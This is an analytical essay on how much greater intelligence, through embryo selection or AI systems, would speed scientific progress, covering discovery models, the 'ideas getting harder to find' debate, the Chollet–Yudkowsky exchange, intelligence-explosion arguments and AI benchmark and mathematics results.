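A simple model assumes that an average of 0.5 researchers per decade, working independently, make each discovery within a field's reach. By chance, nobody makes some of the discoveries, and two or three researchers make others. In a decade, the field makes 39% of the possible discoveries, and about 23% of those have more than one discoverer. If greater ability made success 30% more common, the average would rise to 0.65 and the field would make 48% of the possible discoveries. The 30% increase in successes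 would therefore produce only 21% more discoveries, just under the increase that a λ of 0.75 predicts.

In a crowded field, where each discovery already has an average of two successful researchers, the same improvement would add only 7%. Greater ability would therefore do more for science if researchers also spread out over more problems.

Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases with several discoverers, so their list doesn't show what share of all discoveries were made more than once. Some of the people they credit with the same discovery also found rather different things. On the other hand, many scientists drop a project when a rival publishes first, and that duplicated work goes unrecorded. Not all duplication is wasted, since a second independent result is a good check on the first.

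The sociologist Robert Merton counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other people had also made. He concluded that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists. On this view, other scientists would have made most of the same discoveries without Kelvin, but it would have taken many of them. The argument applies less well to problems that are too hard for nearly everyone, because no one else may be close to solving them.

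### Better researchers and more researchers

The idea production function treats one researcher with twice the ability as equal to two ordinary ones, which is reasonable for some work and badly wrong for other work. Under the logistic model of problem-solving, a researcher has a 1.8% chance of solving a problem four units above her ability. It would take 39 such researchers, working independently, to match the even chance of one researcher four units abler. If they all fail for the same reason, because none of them thinks of a certain approach, 39 won't be enough. But one brilliant researcher couldn't replace 39 people collecting water samples from 39 lakes on the same day.

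Making researchers abler may also lead to less duplicated work than hiring more of them, because it doesn't add competing teams. If λ applied only to the number of researchers, doubling everyone's ability would double the rate of new ideas, while doubling their number would multiply it by only 1.7. However, abler people might all recognise the same promising problem and race to solve it, as physicists often do after a surprising result.

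Average ability can also fall as the number of researchers grows. Ekerdt and Wu report that the share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s, and estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They inferred this from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. The main cause of the decline in their model is the expansion of college education.

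There is more direct evidence of a decline, though its size is harder to estimate. Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the country expanded its doctoral programmes. Ekerdt and Wu compared two American surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997, in which participants took a military aptitude test. Those who became scientists or engineers scored lower in the later survey, with no such drop among other workers.

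A drop in IQ alone can't explain a fall of 49%, because at a multiplier of 1.3 per SD, researchers' average IQ would have had to drop by about 38 points to halve their output. In this model, ability means whatever raises a person's earnings in research, including training and drive. The estimate depends on wages reflecting that ability accurately.

Even a much smaller decline would strengthen Bostrom's case for enhancement over hiring. If newcomers were half as productive as existing scientists, a drug that raised every existing scientist's output by 1% would add as much output as hiring 200,000 newcomers. Existing scientists also already have laboratories.

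### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with progress in several industries. The most striking case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many "effective" researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it includes money for equipment. In medicine, the paper counts clinical trials and biomedical articles, and finds that saving a year of life takes more and more of them.

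Greater ability would offset this only briefly. If the 18-fold increase took about 45 years, the research needed grew by around 6.6% a year. If each SD of ability multiplies output by 1.3, raising every chip engineer's ability by one SD would offset about four years of that growth. Offsetting the full 18-fold increase would take a gain of 11 SDs.

Other researchers dispute what such figures mean. Clancy reviews the argument in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, using the example of American maize. From 1980 to 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year. Because yields were growing, that annual gain fell from 1.5% of the total to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so they would call this a decline in research productivity, while their critics see researchers who achieve as much each year as before. On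 either view, if those researchers became 30% more productive, yields would rise by about two bushels an acre each year instead of 1.5.

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, not from improving old ones. Inventors replaced horses with cars instead of breeding faster horses. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this with their medical data, since the years of life saved include those saved by antibiotics, chemotherapy and later kinds of treatment.

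A more serious challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to data on all American firms with private employees from 1977 to 2021, and looked separately at how research turns into ideas and how ideas turn into growth. Patents per dollar of research rose, as did measures that give more weight to important patents. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 39% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster. This link did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents don't explain declined.

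These are correlations, and patents cover only some ideas. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas could matter more and could be getting scarcer. But their data make it harder to infer a shortage of ideas from slow growth. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that more and better researchers are the obvious remedy only if low gains per researcher are the main constraint. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead be harder to sell, a problem that smarter scientists would do little to solve.

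This evidence concerns technology and firms, but the evidence on science itself is also mixed. Clancy notes that the number of papers per author hardly changed during the 20th century, but papers may contribute less than they used to. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobels went to work published within the previous 20 years, and the share is now closer to half. This could mean that recent discoveries are less important, or only that the committees have a longer backlog of work to recognize.

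In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues reported that papers had become less disruptive, meaning that they less often displace the earlier work they build on. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a critique by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who argue that growth in the number of citations would push the measure down even if papers were just as disruptive as before. According to INSEAD, a business school, Park's group responded to another set of critics by rerunning the analysis with those critics' data and methods, and still found a large decline.

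How much greater ability would help depends on why research has become harder. If the remaining problems need longer or stranger chains of reasoning, ability becomes more valuable as the easy problems run out, because it raises the chance of success by the largest factor on hard problems. If they need bigger trials and more expensive factories, extra ability helps much less.

### The burden of knowledge

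Benjamin Jones thinks that scientists do their great work at older ages because they train for longer, and that this longer training also makes discovery harder. In 2009 he reported that inventors were older at their first invention than their predecessors and worked in larger teams. He argued that people cope by specialising, and then need colleagues to supply the knowledge they lack.

More able people learn faster, so intelligence could plausibly ease this problem. Suppose a scientist spends ten years in advanced training and then does research for 35. If she learned 20% faster, she would finish about 20 months earlier and gain nearly 5% more time for research. This gain is useful but not large, and she would get it only if her university let her graduate early. Exceptional people, such as the children in Stanley's accelerated programmes, might be able to save more time.

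The greater benefit of higher intelligence might be breadth. A biologist who could also master statistics and chemistry would need fewer collaborators and might notice a connection that three specialists would miss. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would add. Better textbooks and reference tools also reduce the burden of learning, without making anyone more intelligent.

### Experiments that thinking can't shorten

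In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria to watch them evolve. They reached 50,000 generations in 2010. Planning the experiment and analysing the results took far less time than waiting for the bacteria to divide, and a cleverer biologist could not have made them divide faster.

Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and half on experiments of this kind. If the scientists think twice as fast, the project takes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of the original time, so the pace rises by a factor of 1/0.75, or about 1.33. However fast they think, the experiments still take half the original time, so the pace can never more than double. The same limit would apply to the vastly sped-up researchers imagined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to AI tools that speed up only one part of a project.

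Some models have no such ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, study AI research, where the experiments are test runs on computers, but their formula would suit other fields:

research input = (thinking)^α × (experiments)^(1 − α)

Here α is the weight on thinking. With α at 0.5 and the quantity of experiments fixed, more thinking always helps, though by less and less:

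| Speed of thought | Pace if half the time is fixed | Research input if thinking can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer for a doubling of speed, but at 100 times the speed, one answer is five times the other. Davidson and Houlden flag their assumption as important, and we can't learn much from data on ordinary scientists about which of the two is right at such speeds.

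The case for replacing experiments with thought is that better thinkers choose better experiments and need fewer of them. If one of a laboratory's 1,000 samples contains a contaminant, a technician who tests them one by one will need about 500 tests on average. A colleague who tests a mixture of material from half the samples, then keeps halving the group that contains the contaminant, will need only ten. In the earlier project, if the scientists thought twice as fast and better planning also halved the time that experiments took, the pace would double instead of rising by a third.

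A test with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities, so even the most intelligent scientist cannot reliably pick out one of 1,000 equally likely samples in fewer than ten tests. A better thinker can use fewer tests only if existing data make some samples more likely than others. The amount of testing that better thinking could eliminate probably varies a good deal by field. A mathematician needs few experiments or none, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years may have to wait ten years.

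### Test scores and national growth

Comparisons between countries could in principle capture all the effects together, including duplication, bottlenecks and the benefits that able people bring to others. Using international mathematics and science tests from 50 countries, the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found in 2012 that countries whose students scored one standard deviation higher had grown about two percentage points a year faster between 1960 and 2000. Over 40 years, that difference would make average income more than twice what it would otherwise have been.

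In related work, they looked separately at the shares of students with basic skills and with top scores. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of top scorers was associated with 1.3 points more growth a year, compared with 0.3 points for the same increase in the share with basic skills. However, ten points is a huge change in the share of top scorers, because only a few per cent of students in most countries score that high.

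Hanushek and Woessmann knew that growth could improve schools, or that good government could improve both, so they tried several checks. In one, immigrants to the United States from high-scoring countries earned more if they had gone to school at home, but not if they had gone to school in America, which suggests that the home schools had taught something valuable. This is decent evidence that skills raise earnings, but weaker evidence for the size of the effect on national growth, where a few fast-growing East Asian economies strongly influence the estimate. In 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye found a much weaker relation when they compared test scores with growth in the years that followed.

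Economic growth is also a poor measure of scientific progress. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and medicines that other countries invented, without adding to the world's stock of ideas. Better-educated workers probably help it do so. A two-point increase in one country's growth therefore doesn't imply that science would speed up if scores rose everywhere.

Compilations of national IQs, which some writers use instead of school tests, are much less reliable. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published the best-known one in 2002. It had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative, and the figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for people with developmental disabilities. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later reviewed the African data and found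 that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many samples with higher scores, without a consistent rule. Even with good samples, measurement invariance would be a problem, because a matrix puzzle may not measure the same thing in a child with years of schooling as in a child with none.

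## Arguments about minds beyond the human range

Forecasters have used studies of gifted children and eminent scientists to estimate what far more intelligent minds would add to science. Their estimates range from almost no gain to a hundredfold gain per scientist.

### The Uncertain Future

In 2009 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published The Uncertain Future, a forecasting tool that turned users' guesses about several technologies into a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. Smarter scientists would bring that date forward, and *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* (Shulman, 2009) explained to users one technique that might produce them. Biologists would breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory, keeping those with the most promising genes from each generation. Users estimated how much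 more productive the resulting people would be than the average scientist if they went into research.

Users could load preset answers, each tied to published research:

| Evidence behind the preset | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Gladwell's version of the threshold hypothesis | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Openness to experience is heritable | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| IQ is heritable | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
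| Lubinski's one-in-10,000 cohort | 3.2 | 100 | 3,200 |

The tool stored these medians as 0.11, 0.2826, 0.3010 and 2, and the table treats them as exponents of ten. This is a fairly safe inference, because the text beside the Lubinski preset mentions a multiplier as high as 100 or even 1,000, and 0.3010 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.

The Lubinski preset goes far beyond what the study found, which was that high scorers did only about as well as graduate students from leading programmes. The high scorers were about fifty times as likely as American adults overall to have a doctorate, but that is an effect on who enters the field, and the tool's question was about people who had already become scientists. At a multiplier of 1.5 per SD, a scientist would have to be more than 11 SDs above her average colleague to do the work of 100 such colleagues.

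The forecast depends heavily on the choice of preset. According to *A9 Math*, the tool's technical notes, the model starts with 100,000 researchers and adds the selected ones from the age of 20. If 1,000 of them start work each year, they add the equivalent of 1,300 ordinary researchers a year at the Gladwell median and 100,000 at the Lubinski median, enough to double the world's research effort in the first year. The model assumes that a million researchers achieve as much in one year as a thousand do in a thousand years, so it makes no allowance for duplicated work.

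### The best of ten embryos

A couple's embryos differ genetically for the same reason that brothers and sisters do. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what parents would gain by implanting the one with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain is

gain = (average lead of the best of n embryos, in SDs) × (SD of predicted IQ among the embryos)

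The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 SDs above the mean. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, gives the assumed SD as 7.5 points, which makes the gain 11.5 points. A perfect genetic predictor would produce that SD if the summed effects of genes explained half of the variance in IQ. The total variance is 15², or 225, so genes would explain 112.5. Half of that, 56.25, is variance between children of the same parents, and its square root is 7.5.

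The right-hand column shows what happens with a much weaker predictor:

| Embryos | Lead of the best (SDs) | Gain if the SD is 7.5 | Gain if the SD is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 |

Shulman and Bostrom called human capital a major input to scientific progress, but they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. That seems about right, even with the generous SD they assumed. If each SD of IQ multiplies a scientist's output by 1.3 to 1.5, a gain of 11.5 points would make each selected scientist 22% to 36% more productive. If every child gained 11.5 points, more than nine times as many people would score above 145 on today's IQ scale. If only one child in a hundred were selected as an embryo and gained that much, the number would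 rise by about 8%.

They thought much larger changes would need eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Biologists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross these, and start again. If every round added as much as the first, ten rounds would add 115 points, raising an average IQ of 100 to 215. On a normal curve, nobody who has ever lived would be expected to score that high, so 215 can't be read as a rank among people. It is a sum of estimated genetic effects, and nobody knows whether those effects would still add up so far outside the range in which researchers measured them. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen raises this problem in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and thinks the technique may not be feasible for decades.

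### Prediction and sales in 2026

Real predictors are much weaker than the one Shulman and Bostrom assumed. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used an estimate that common genetic variants explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Selecting from ten embryos with even an ideal polygenic score would then gain only about six points. The scores he considered captured 4.9%, so the formula above gives a gain of between three and four points.

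Most couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos. Branwen puts the typical number at around five. The best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. He estimated a realistic gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points, using 2016 scores and records from two groups of IVF patients.

Companies claim larger gains from embryo selection. In September 2026 the American firm Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is about seven points with ten embryos, or about five with five.

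Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. The formula converts that into seven points, so the firm's figures are at least consistent with one another. The 19% is above Gusev's 14% ceiling, but the two claims could both be true, because Nucleus adjusted for the unreliability of the short reasoning test the siblings took. If that test had a reliability of 0.6, 14% of the variance in scores would correspond to 23% of the variance in the underlying ability.

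If a score explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more able one only about 64% of the time. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately pick the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

Independent specialists are mostly cautious. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, the bioethicist Martschenko and the sociologist Trejo (2026) add that the scores work poorly for people without European ancestry and partly measure social circumstance. They name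 Herasight as another company that sells tests for intelligence, and note that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic selection, although loopholes remain.

Comparing siblings removes much of the influence of social circumstance. Sibling comparisons are better evidence for embryo selection than comparisons between people are for most other treatments, because chance decides which half of each parent's genes a child gets. But Nucleus checked its score against a reasoning test, and the closest evidence on research is still the Finnish comparison of brothers, which used IQ rather than genes. Gusev also describes a puzzling correlation of about −0.59 in British data between the effects of genetic variants on a child's own intelligence and the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. He suspects unknown confounding, which could distort the scores too.

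The first child born after selection with a polygenic score arrived in mid-2020, according to Branwen, so results on research careers are decades away.

### Should anyone try?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for stronger ways to amplify human intelligence, has given arguments on both sides. His main argument in favour is that some problems, above all making advanced AI safe, may be too hard for anyone now working on them, and that hiring more people of ordinary ability is a poor substitute for smarter people. In the logistic model of problem-solving, extra ability raises the chance of success most on the hardest problems, which supports his argument.

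The strongest objection he considers is that very able people might also build dangerous AI sooner. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading-group page about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, made the more general point that smarter people can come up with more dangerous ideas. Which effect is larger depends on what people with amplified intelligence choose to work on, and psychometric research provides little evidence about that.

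Embryo selection is also slow. An embryo selected in 2026 would become a working scientist around 2050. If advanced AI arrives much earlier, embryo selection can do little to make it safe or speed it up. A method that worked on adults would avoid the delay, but the training and drug experiments give little reason to expect one soon.

### Chollet: IQ 170 and IQ 130

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, used data on gifted people to argue the opposite of the Lubinski preset. In a 2017 essay, he accepted that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70, but he thought this relation does not hold at higher scores. He saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130.

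Chollet gave the examples of the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had an IQ of 124. Many unremarkable scientists score the same. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more would ever solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

Chollet argued that circumstances limit what a very able person can do. Someone born 10,000 years ago with an exceptional brain would have had no writing, little knowledge to learn and few hard problems to practise on. He thought the same limit would apply to an AI with a superhuman brain. He reasoned that if such a brain could achieve much more in our world, people with very high IQs would already be achieving much more than everyone else.

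### How good is the evidence?

The two famous scores are weak evidence, because each is a single number that the scientist himself reported. Feynman's came from a school test, and he later became one of the winners of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. A child's score also predicts the adult's only roughly. If the two correlate at 0.8, children who all score 126 will have adult IQs with an SD of nine points. People also repeat these two numbers because they are surprisingly low. Anne Roe's 64 eminent scientists are a better sample. Their median verbal score converted to an IQ of about 166, although that conversion is doubtful too.

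A score of 170 is even harder to interpret. The main Wechsler tests stop at 160, and many higher scores come from the old mental-age quotient. A precocious six-year-old could reach 170 on that measure while being much less rare than a modern score of 170 implies. Chollet's figure of 50,000 people is consistent with a normal curve whose standard deviation is 16. With the usual 15, the figure would be about 11,500.

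Rarity matters more than either problem, as it did with Terman's missed laureates. For each person with an IQ of 170 or more, about 25,000 people score between 125 and 135. If people in the higher group were 1,000 times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still produce 25 times as many great discoverers. Finding two famous scientists with IQs in the 120s is therefore compatible with almost any multiplier.

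Chollet's question about the 50,000 has a similar answer. Suppose one person in a million with an IQ of 130 makes a discovery like Watson's, which would mean about 300 such discoverers are alive today. If each additional standard deviation of IQ multiplied that chance by 1.5, the chance would be about three in a million at an IQ of 170. The 50,000 would then be expected to produce only 0.15 such discoverers, even though each person's chance would be three times as high as at an IQ of 130.

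No study could easily fill the gap. Only five or six American children a year would score 170 or more on a modern scale. A researcher would need about 200 of them, and as many people in a comparison group, to reliably detect that an achievement was twice as common among them, at 20% instead of 10%. Finding that many would mean testing every child in the country for more than three decades. In 1984 the psychologist David Feldman compared 26 people from Terman's study who had scored above 180 as children with 26 others from the study, and found only modest differences. A comparison that small would miss a doubling from 10% to 20% about five times in six.

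Chollet was right that there was no evidence of a difference between IQs of 130 and 170, but a study that could have found one is barely possible. There is evidence against him over a slightly lower range of IQs. In the American studies of precocious children, those near the top of the highest 1% later held more patents than those near the bottom of it, although both groups had IQs above 130.

His claim about circumstances is stronger, and the lower output of olympiad competitors from poor countries supports it. But ability also mattered in the olympiad data, so circumstances can limit output without making ability irrelevant.

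### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly objected that we can learn very little about other kinds of mind from differences between people. He described humans as "one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space".

He supported this with an argument from genetics. If a complicated mental ability needed ten parts, each dependent on a gene that half the population carries, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and natural selection would rarely act on the complete set. Complex machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of it. Einstein's brain must therefore have had the same basic machinery as anyone else's, with small differences in size and quality. A mind with new machinery, or with a brain 100 times as large, could differ from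 Einstein's far more than his differed from an average person's.

Yudkowsky compared Chollet's reasoning to arguing that no human could reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzee failed to build a rocket. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed the best players. No human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters, so human limits clearly don't apply to other minds in Go.

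The argument refutes the claim that superhuman minds would be no better at science, but AlphaGo Zero is a doubtful guide to how much better they would be. It could play millions of games against itself very quickly and get the result of each one immediately, whereas a biologist has to wait for her cells to grow. The chimpanzee comparison has a similar weakness. Humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, so the Moon landing doesn't measure the value of a better brain alone.

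Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, in which thinking can partly replace experiments, that implies a weight of about 0.57 on thinking. If experiments instead took a fixed amount of time, they could make up no more than 2% of the work for progress to speed up that much. That might be true of some software research, but it is far too low for most laboratory science. The guess is also only about speed, and someone who thinks 1,000 times faster might still never have the idea that solves a problem.

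### Does the reply stop optimists too?

If the small human range can't set an upper limit on other minds, we can't use it to estimate how steeply their output would rise either. If each SD multiplied output by 1.5, ten SDs would multiply it by 58 and twenty by more than 3,000. But these figures assume that the curve stays exponential, and linear and saturating curves fit the human data almost as well. The change of machinery that makes Chollet's limit unreliable also makes "ten SDs above human" hard to interpret, because an SD measures how much people differ from one another.

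Yudkowsky's argument needs less evidence than an optimistic forecast does. Chollet claimed that much greater intelligence would add little, and Yudkowsky can cast doubt on that by showing one plausible way it could be wrong. A forecaster who predicts a hundredfold gain needs evidence for the size of the gain.

Yudkowsky argues that hominid brains could grow steadily larger over several million years, despite the extra energy they needed, only if each increase in size brought increasing benefits. This argument does compare different kinds of brain, but the benefits were to survival and reproduction, and some may have come from managing allies and rivals. It isn't clear how to convert these benefits into papers or discoveries.

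### Chalmers's premise

Scientists could use greater intelligence to create still more intelligent minds, so a small first gain might lead to a very large one. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the assumption behind this argument in 2010. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each generation of AI were 10% more intelligent than its designers, the 25th generation would be nearly 11 times as intelligent as the first designers. Chalmers acknowledged that returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 21% above that of the first designers.

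He thought small increases were more likely to have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, whose ability was not so far above the average person's on the scale of all possible minds. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is an inference from differences between people, like the Lubinski preset, and it is open to the same objections. Turing also had an excellent mathematical education, and others were working on similar ideas at the same time. Alonzo Church solved the problem behind Turing's 1936 paper slightly earlier by another method.

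Calling a mind "10% more intelligent" also requires a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks. Chalmers avoided this problem by applying the argument to any measurable capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of that capacity, provided that other important abilities rise along with it. This version is logically tidy, but someone still has to find such a capacity and show that its returns don't diminish.

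### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a claim as extraordinary as Chalmers's needs much better evidence. Observations like the one about Turing suggest at most that returns are good over a short range, but an intelligence explosion requires them to stay good for many generations. Thorstad gave several reasons to doubt that they would: ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and chips and energy run into physical limits.

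An optimist can accept that ideas get harder to find and still expect growth to accelerate, because AI systems would be both the product of the research and the researchers. In the idea production function (Ȧ = χ × A^φ × Z^λ), A can stand for the quality of AI software, and Z for the research effort of the AI systems that run on it. If Z rises in proportion to A, then

Ȧ is proportional to A^(φ + λ)

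and growth speeds up whenever φ + λ is greater than 1. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, the sum is 1.25 and growth accelerates, although φ is well below 1. With φ at −2, the sum is −1.25 and growth fades. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, and data from human research give very different values of φ for different industries. The formula also leaves out the limits on experiments and computing power, which could slow growth in either case.

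Thorstad also cited evidence that exponential increases in computing power had brought only steady, linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. This is good evidence of diminishing returns if every point on the scale represents the same amount of improvement, which is doubtful in chess. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how useful the improvement is, so we have to decide which quantity matters for research before we can judge whether its returns diminish.

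### Research judgement in units of human spread

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a narrower measure than intelligence. Its model of AI progress includes "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. The group measures an AI's taste relative to the spread among human researchers. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher at a leading AI company is twice that person's lead over the median researcher there.

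This unit improves on IQ because it is tied to the value of a researcher's work. It also accounts for limited computing power, which makes choosing good experiments especially valuable. But the main evidence for how much better the best researchers are is still colleagues' opinions and forecasters' guesses. A researcher whose experiments usually succeed may have better judgement, or she may have had first choice of projects and computers.

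Any error in the estimate for humans also grows when forecasters extend it beyond the human range. Suppose the best human researcher gets four times as much from the same computing power as the median one, and equal leads always multiply value by the same factor. A superintelligent researcher with three times that lead over the median would get 4³, or 64, times as much. If the best human gets only twice as much as the median, the superintelligent researcher would get 2³, or 8, times as much.

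## Test scores and research output of AI systems

AI systems already do some research, and their test scores have risen much faster than those of any human population. Unlike the human evidence, the evidence from AI includes a large rise in measured ability followed within months by output that outsiders can inspect.

### A general factor across models

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; final version in *Intelligence*, 2024), Ilić and Gignac applied Spearman's methods to benchmark scores, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a subtest. The benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.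 In people, g typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

Other analyses differ on the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. These results count against the assumption that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes to many leaderboards.

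The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which resembles the logistic model of problem-solving, estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. As with IQ, the zero point is a convention, so a score about a third higher does not mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

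Expressing Astra's lead in standard deviations (SDs) would not help much here either, because nobody can say which models belong in a representative sample, whereas IQ has a reference population. Adding twenty old, weak models to the list would increase the SD and shrink Astra's lead in SD units, even though Astra had not changed.

### Why models' scores rise together

Suppose that among models of the same generation, mathematics and writing scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The next generation scores four points higher on both, on average. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from the two generations, each test has a variance of 5 (1 within generations and 4 between them), and the covariance is 4. The correlation is therefore 0.8, even though a model's mathematics score does not predict its writing score within a generation.

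The same thing would happen if psychologists pooled children aged five to fifteen. Vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because both increase with age. IQ tests adjust for age, but most comparisons of AI models don't adjust for generation. Model size has a similar effect. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

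Shared training is another likely cause of the general factor. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, many are variants of one another, and developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes the factor entirely to training data, architecture and similar causes, and claims it has nothing in common with human g. The paper states this as a theorem but doesn't test it. Its data show another difficulty with giving human tests to models: eight models all got full marks on a 50-item knowledge test, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

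The factor across models is still informative about gains. Developers have found that more computing power and data raise nearly every score, whereas nobody has found an equivalent for human g. But the factor was extracted from benchmarks, so estimating how much a higher score adds to research requires a measure of research output, even for a benchmark with a high loading.

### From test problems to open problems

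Mathematics provides the clearest comparison. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

Over the same period, AI systems produced a growing number of results on problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with computer-checked proofs that it said cost about $2,000 in total. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI reported that a result took, on average, about as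 much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's claim to have fully solved 63% of 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI was claiming full solutions to about 6% of them.

An AI model can solve nearly every problem on the hardest mathematics benchmark and still fail on most open problems. Under the logistic model, one more unit of ability would raise a benchmark score of 97.6% only to 99.1%, but would raise a 6% success rate on open problems to about 14%, more than doubling it. The 97.6% and 6% figures come from different AI models, and OpenAI chose the open problems, so this is only an illustration. It suggests why research output can surge while test scores hardly move. Epoch's index shows no comparable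 surge, having risen by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, close to its usual pace since 2024.

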